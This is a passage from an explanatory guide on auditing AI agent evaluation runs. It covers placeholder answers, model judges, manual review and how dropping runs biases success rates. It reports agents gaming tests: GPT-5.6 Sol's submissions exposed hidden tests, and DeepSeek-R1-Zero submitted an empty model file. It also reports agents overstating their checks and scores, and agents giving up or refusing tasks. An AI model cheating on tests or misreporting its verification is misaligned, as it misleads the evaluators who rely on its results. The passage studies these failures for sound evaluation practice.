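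Automatic tracing also depends on what the program counts as using a source. Wiedmann and colleagues first searched for commands that named a specialist model's location. By that measure, agents on one task used AstroSage, an astronomy model, in 66.1% of runs. When they also counted scripts that loaded the model, the figure rose to 99.8%. An evaluator who relied on the first search would have concluded that agents ignored the model in a third of the runs.

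Some tasks don't require an answer to be traceable to a source. For example, guessing is legitimate in a word puzzle that gives feedback on each guess. Before reading any runs, the evaluator should therefore write down what evidence a supported answer to each task would leave.

### What the agent said about its answer

An agent's final message, code comments and recorded reasoning can show whether it regarded its answer as a guess. The evaluator should look for admissions such as "could not verify" and for claims such as "I ran the decoder", then check the claims against the tool calls. Wiedmann and colleagues similarly told the language model that classified their runs to treat the agent's reports about itself as claims to confirm or contradict.

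An agent's confidence alone is weak evidence. Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to predict their scores in half of the configurations they tested, and on average the agents predicted higher scores than they got. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, and its predictions were slightly too low. The researchers also looked at how agents using two other models checked their work. In about three quarters of runs, the agents checked only the format. An agent that reports "I verified the output" may therefore have confirmed only that the file had the right columns.

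Asking those two models for better checks hardly changed how often they compared their answers with reference data. They did so in 19% of runs with no instruction to verify, and in 22% when the prompt told them not to submit unless their own checks were convincing.

This step would raise a false alarm on an agent that adds "this may be wrong" to a correctly decoded flag, and it would miss an agent that states a guess as fact or doesn't say where the guess came from.

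### One narrow question at a time

A model judge can interpret material that simple searches can't. But if the evaluator asks it whether a run was "a genuine attempt", the judge has to supply its own definition. Answers to narrower questions are easier to check. The evaluator could ask whether any tool call examined the program named in the task, which message contains the first evidence for the answer, and whether the final message to the user labels the answer as a guess.

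The judge should be able to answer "unclear" and should cite the messages it relied on. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking the judge for an explanation before the label. They found that scanners sometimes started solving the task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt has to make clear that the run is over.

Wiedmann and colleagues gave the judge separate prompts for six aspects of a run, including its result, the root cause of any error, the checks the agent made and the quality of its code. They let the judge report that it had found no error, and told it not to invent a cause or count as an error a failed approach that the agent had noticed and abandoned.

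Their prompt about results is much broader, covering success, crashes and gaming together. Its signs of gaming include "a suspiciously trivial method for a result this good", which could also describe an efficient solution. A broad prompt suited the researchers because they wanted free-text descriptions to group into categories later, but an evaluator who needs a count should split it up. The researchers didn't report how often the judge's labels agreed with human ones.

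Kirgis and colleagues wanted to find failures on τ-bench that were the benchmark's fault. They arranged their questions so that the judge stopped early if the run had passed, if the agent had clearly broken the company's policy, or if it had ignored the user's main request. Otherwise, the judge looked for an ambiguous instruction or a mistake in the answer key.

Even with these steps, the judges flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 missed two faulty tasks and flagged 35 of the 50, but the manual check confirmed only 23 of those flags. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one and flagged 33, of which 24 were confirmed. These figures measure how well the judges found faulty tasks, so their accuracy on placeholder answers could be better or worse.

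A judge's mistakes also depend on how much of the transcript it reads. If it stops at the first refusal, it will wrongly flag an agent that refuses once and then attempts the task, so Dubois and colleagues had their scanner read whole transcripts. A dummy flag that an agent submits early and later replaces could cause the same false alarm. But a judge that reads a very long transcript in one pass may miss something in the middle.

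### Reading flagged and unflagged runs

Suppose the checks flag 45 of the 200 runs. A person should read all 45 and a random sample of the other 155, shuffled together so that the order doesn't reveal which runs were flagged. The sample can reveal cases that the checks missed, but if they had missed 13 runs, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. With so few transcripts, an evaluator who needs an exact count may prefer to read all 155.

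Human reviewers also make both kinds of mistake. They may take an expert's shortcut for a lucky guess, or believe a fluent explanation that the agent wrote after guessing. Kirgis and colleagues compared their manual check of the 50 τ-bench tasks with one by a team at Amazon, and the two checks agreed on only 41 tasks. Reviewers should therefore be able to mark a run as unclear, and the evaluator should report how many runs they marked this way.

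The reviewer should call a run gaming only if the transcript shows the agent's purpose, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty `model.pkl`. For most dummy flags, "unsupported answer" is a more accurate label.

Clear instructions make these judgements easier. After CAISI rewrote ambiguous rules in its task prompts, its reviewing tool raised fewer false alarms. Under one of the new rules, an agent fails if it causes the required damage without using the specified vulnerability. A reviewer can apply this rule without guessing what the agent thought was allowed.

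### Four success rates from the same runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing passes and failures before doing anything more complicated. Suppose the review finds that six of the 80 passes (7.5%) were unsupported guesses made without real work, and that the agent made no real attempt in 25 of the 120 failures (21%). These non-attempts distort the meaning of the zeros more than they inflate the score.

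| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline pass rate | 80/200 | 40% |
| Supported passes | 74/200 | 37% |
| Success among genuine attempts | 74/169 | 43.8% |
| Upper bound if all 31 excluded runs could have succeeded | (74 + 31)/200 | 52.5% |

The headline rate includes every answer the scorer accepted. Someone deciding whether to use the agent as it is should look at the 37%, because a refusal is no more useful to them than a wrong answer. The 43.8% shows how often the agent succeeded when it tried. The 52.5% is probably too high, since it assumes a real attempt would have succeeded in every excluded run. But someone assessing whether an agent could carry out a dangerous attack may need to know how high the true figure could be.

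The range from 37% to 52.5% covers only what might have happened in the 31 excluded runs and treats the other 95 failures as final. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty due to chance. If the 200 runs were independent, the 37% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The real margin is likely to be wider because the runs cover only 20 tasks.

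The results also depend on how the evaluator classifies guesses. If the agent had worked hard before making the six lucky guesses, those runs would be genuine attempts with unsupported answers. They would go back into the denominator, making the success rate 74/175, or 42.3%. Unlucky guesses need the same treatment, because dropping a lucky guess when the agent did no work but keeping an unlucky one as a genuine failure makes the success rate too low.

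New runs could narrow the range. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning tasks after a refusal, and an evaluator could do the same after a placeholder. It would be worth rerunning some ordinary failures too, to see how many pass on a second try anyway.

### Why dropping runs can bias the result

The 43.8% pass rate would be a reasonable estimate for all 200 runs if the agent had given up at random, but it is too high if the agent gave up mostly on hard tasks. Suppose that 100 of the runs were on easy tasks, and that the agent tried all of them and passed 64. Suppose also that the other 100 were on hard tasks and included all 31 excluded runs, and that the agent passed 10 of the remaining 69, or 14.5%.

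Dropping the 31 runs leaves 100 easy runs and only 69 hard ones, so the easy tasks count for more than they should. Weighting the two groups equally again gives an estimate of (64% + 14.5%)/2, or about 39%. Even that may be too high, because the agent may have given up in the runs that were going worst.

Dropping runs can also reward an agent for quitting. A second agent that made a genuine attempt in all 200 runs and passed 74 would score 37%. The first agent also passed 74 through genuine attempts, but it scores 43.8% because the 31 runs in which it stopped trying are dropped.

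Wiedmann and colleagues ran into a related problem because agents that ran out of time received no score. When the smallest model had 20 minutes per task instead of five, its average score on three tasks fell by 0.067. They concluded that part of the drop came from weaker runs that finished only under the longer limit and so entered the average. When they compared only configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, the averages were almost the same, at 0.81 for five minutes and 0.82 for 20.

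CAISI suggests discarding runs that break a test's rules if they are rare, and possibly marking them as failures if they are common. In the example, discarding the 31 runs gives a score of 43.8%, and marking them as failures gives 37%. Discarding one or two runs would barely change the score, but 31 of 200 is too many to leave out without explanation.

Dropping a faulty task for every agent is safer, because the decision doesn't depend on how one agent behaved. After Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty τ-bench tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Fixing the scoring may not explain the whole rise, since the remaining tasks may also be easier than the removed ones.

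### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A much larger gap appeared when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, although it involved cheating rather than placeholders. METR says a model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's preliminary submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

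METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
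| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating runs instead left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which helps explain why the upper limit equals more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

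A run that exposes a hidden test could arguably count as a success, because writing the code to do that takes skill. That argument doesn't apply to `flag{placeholder}`, which an evaluator would either count as a failure or discard. In METR's case, that choice alone changed the estimate by a factor of six.
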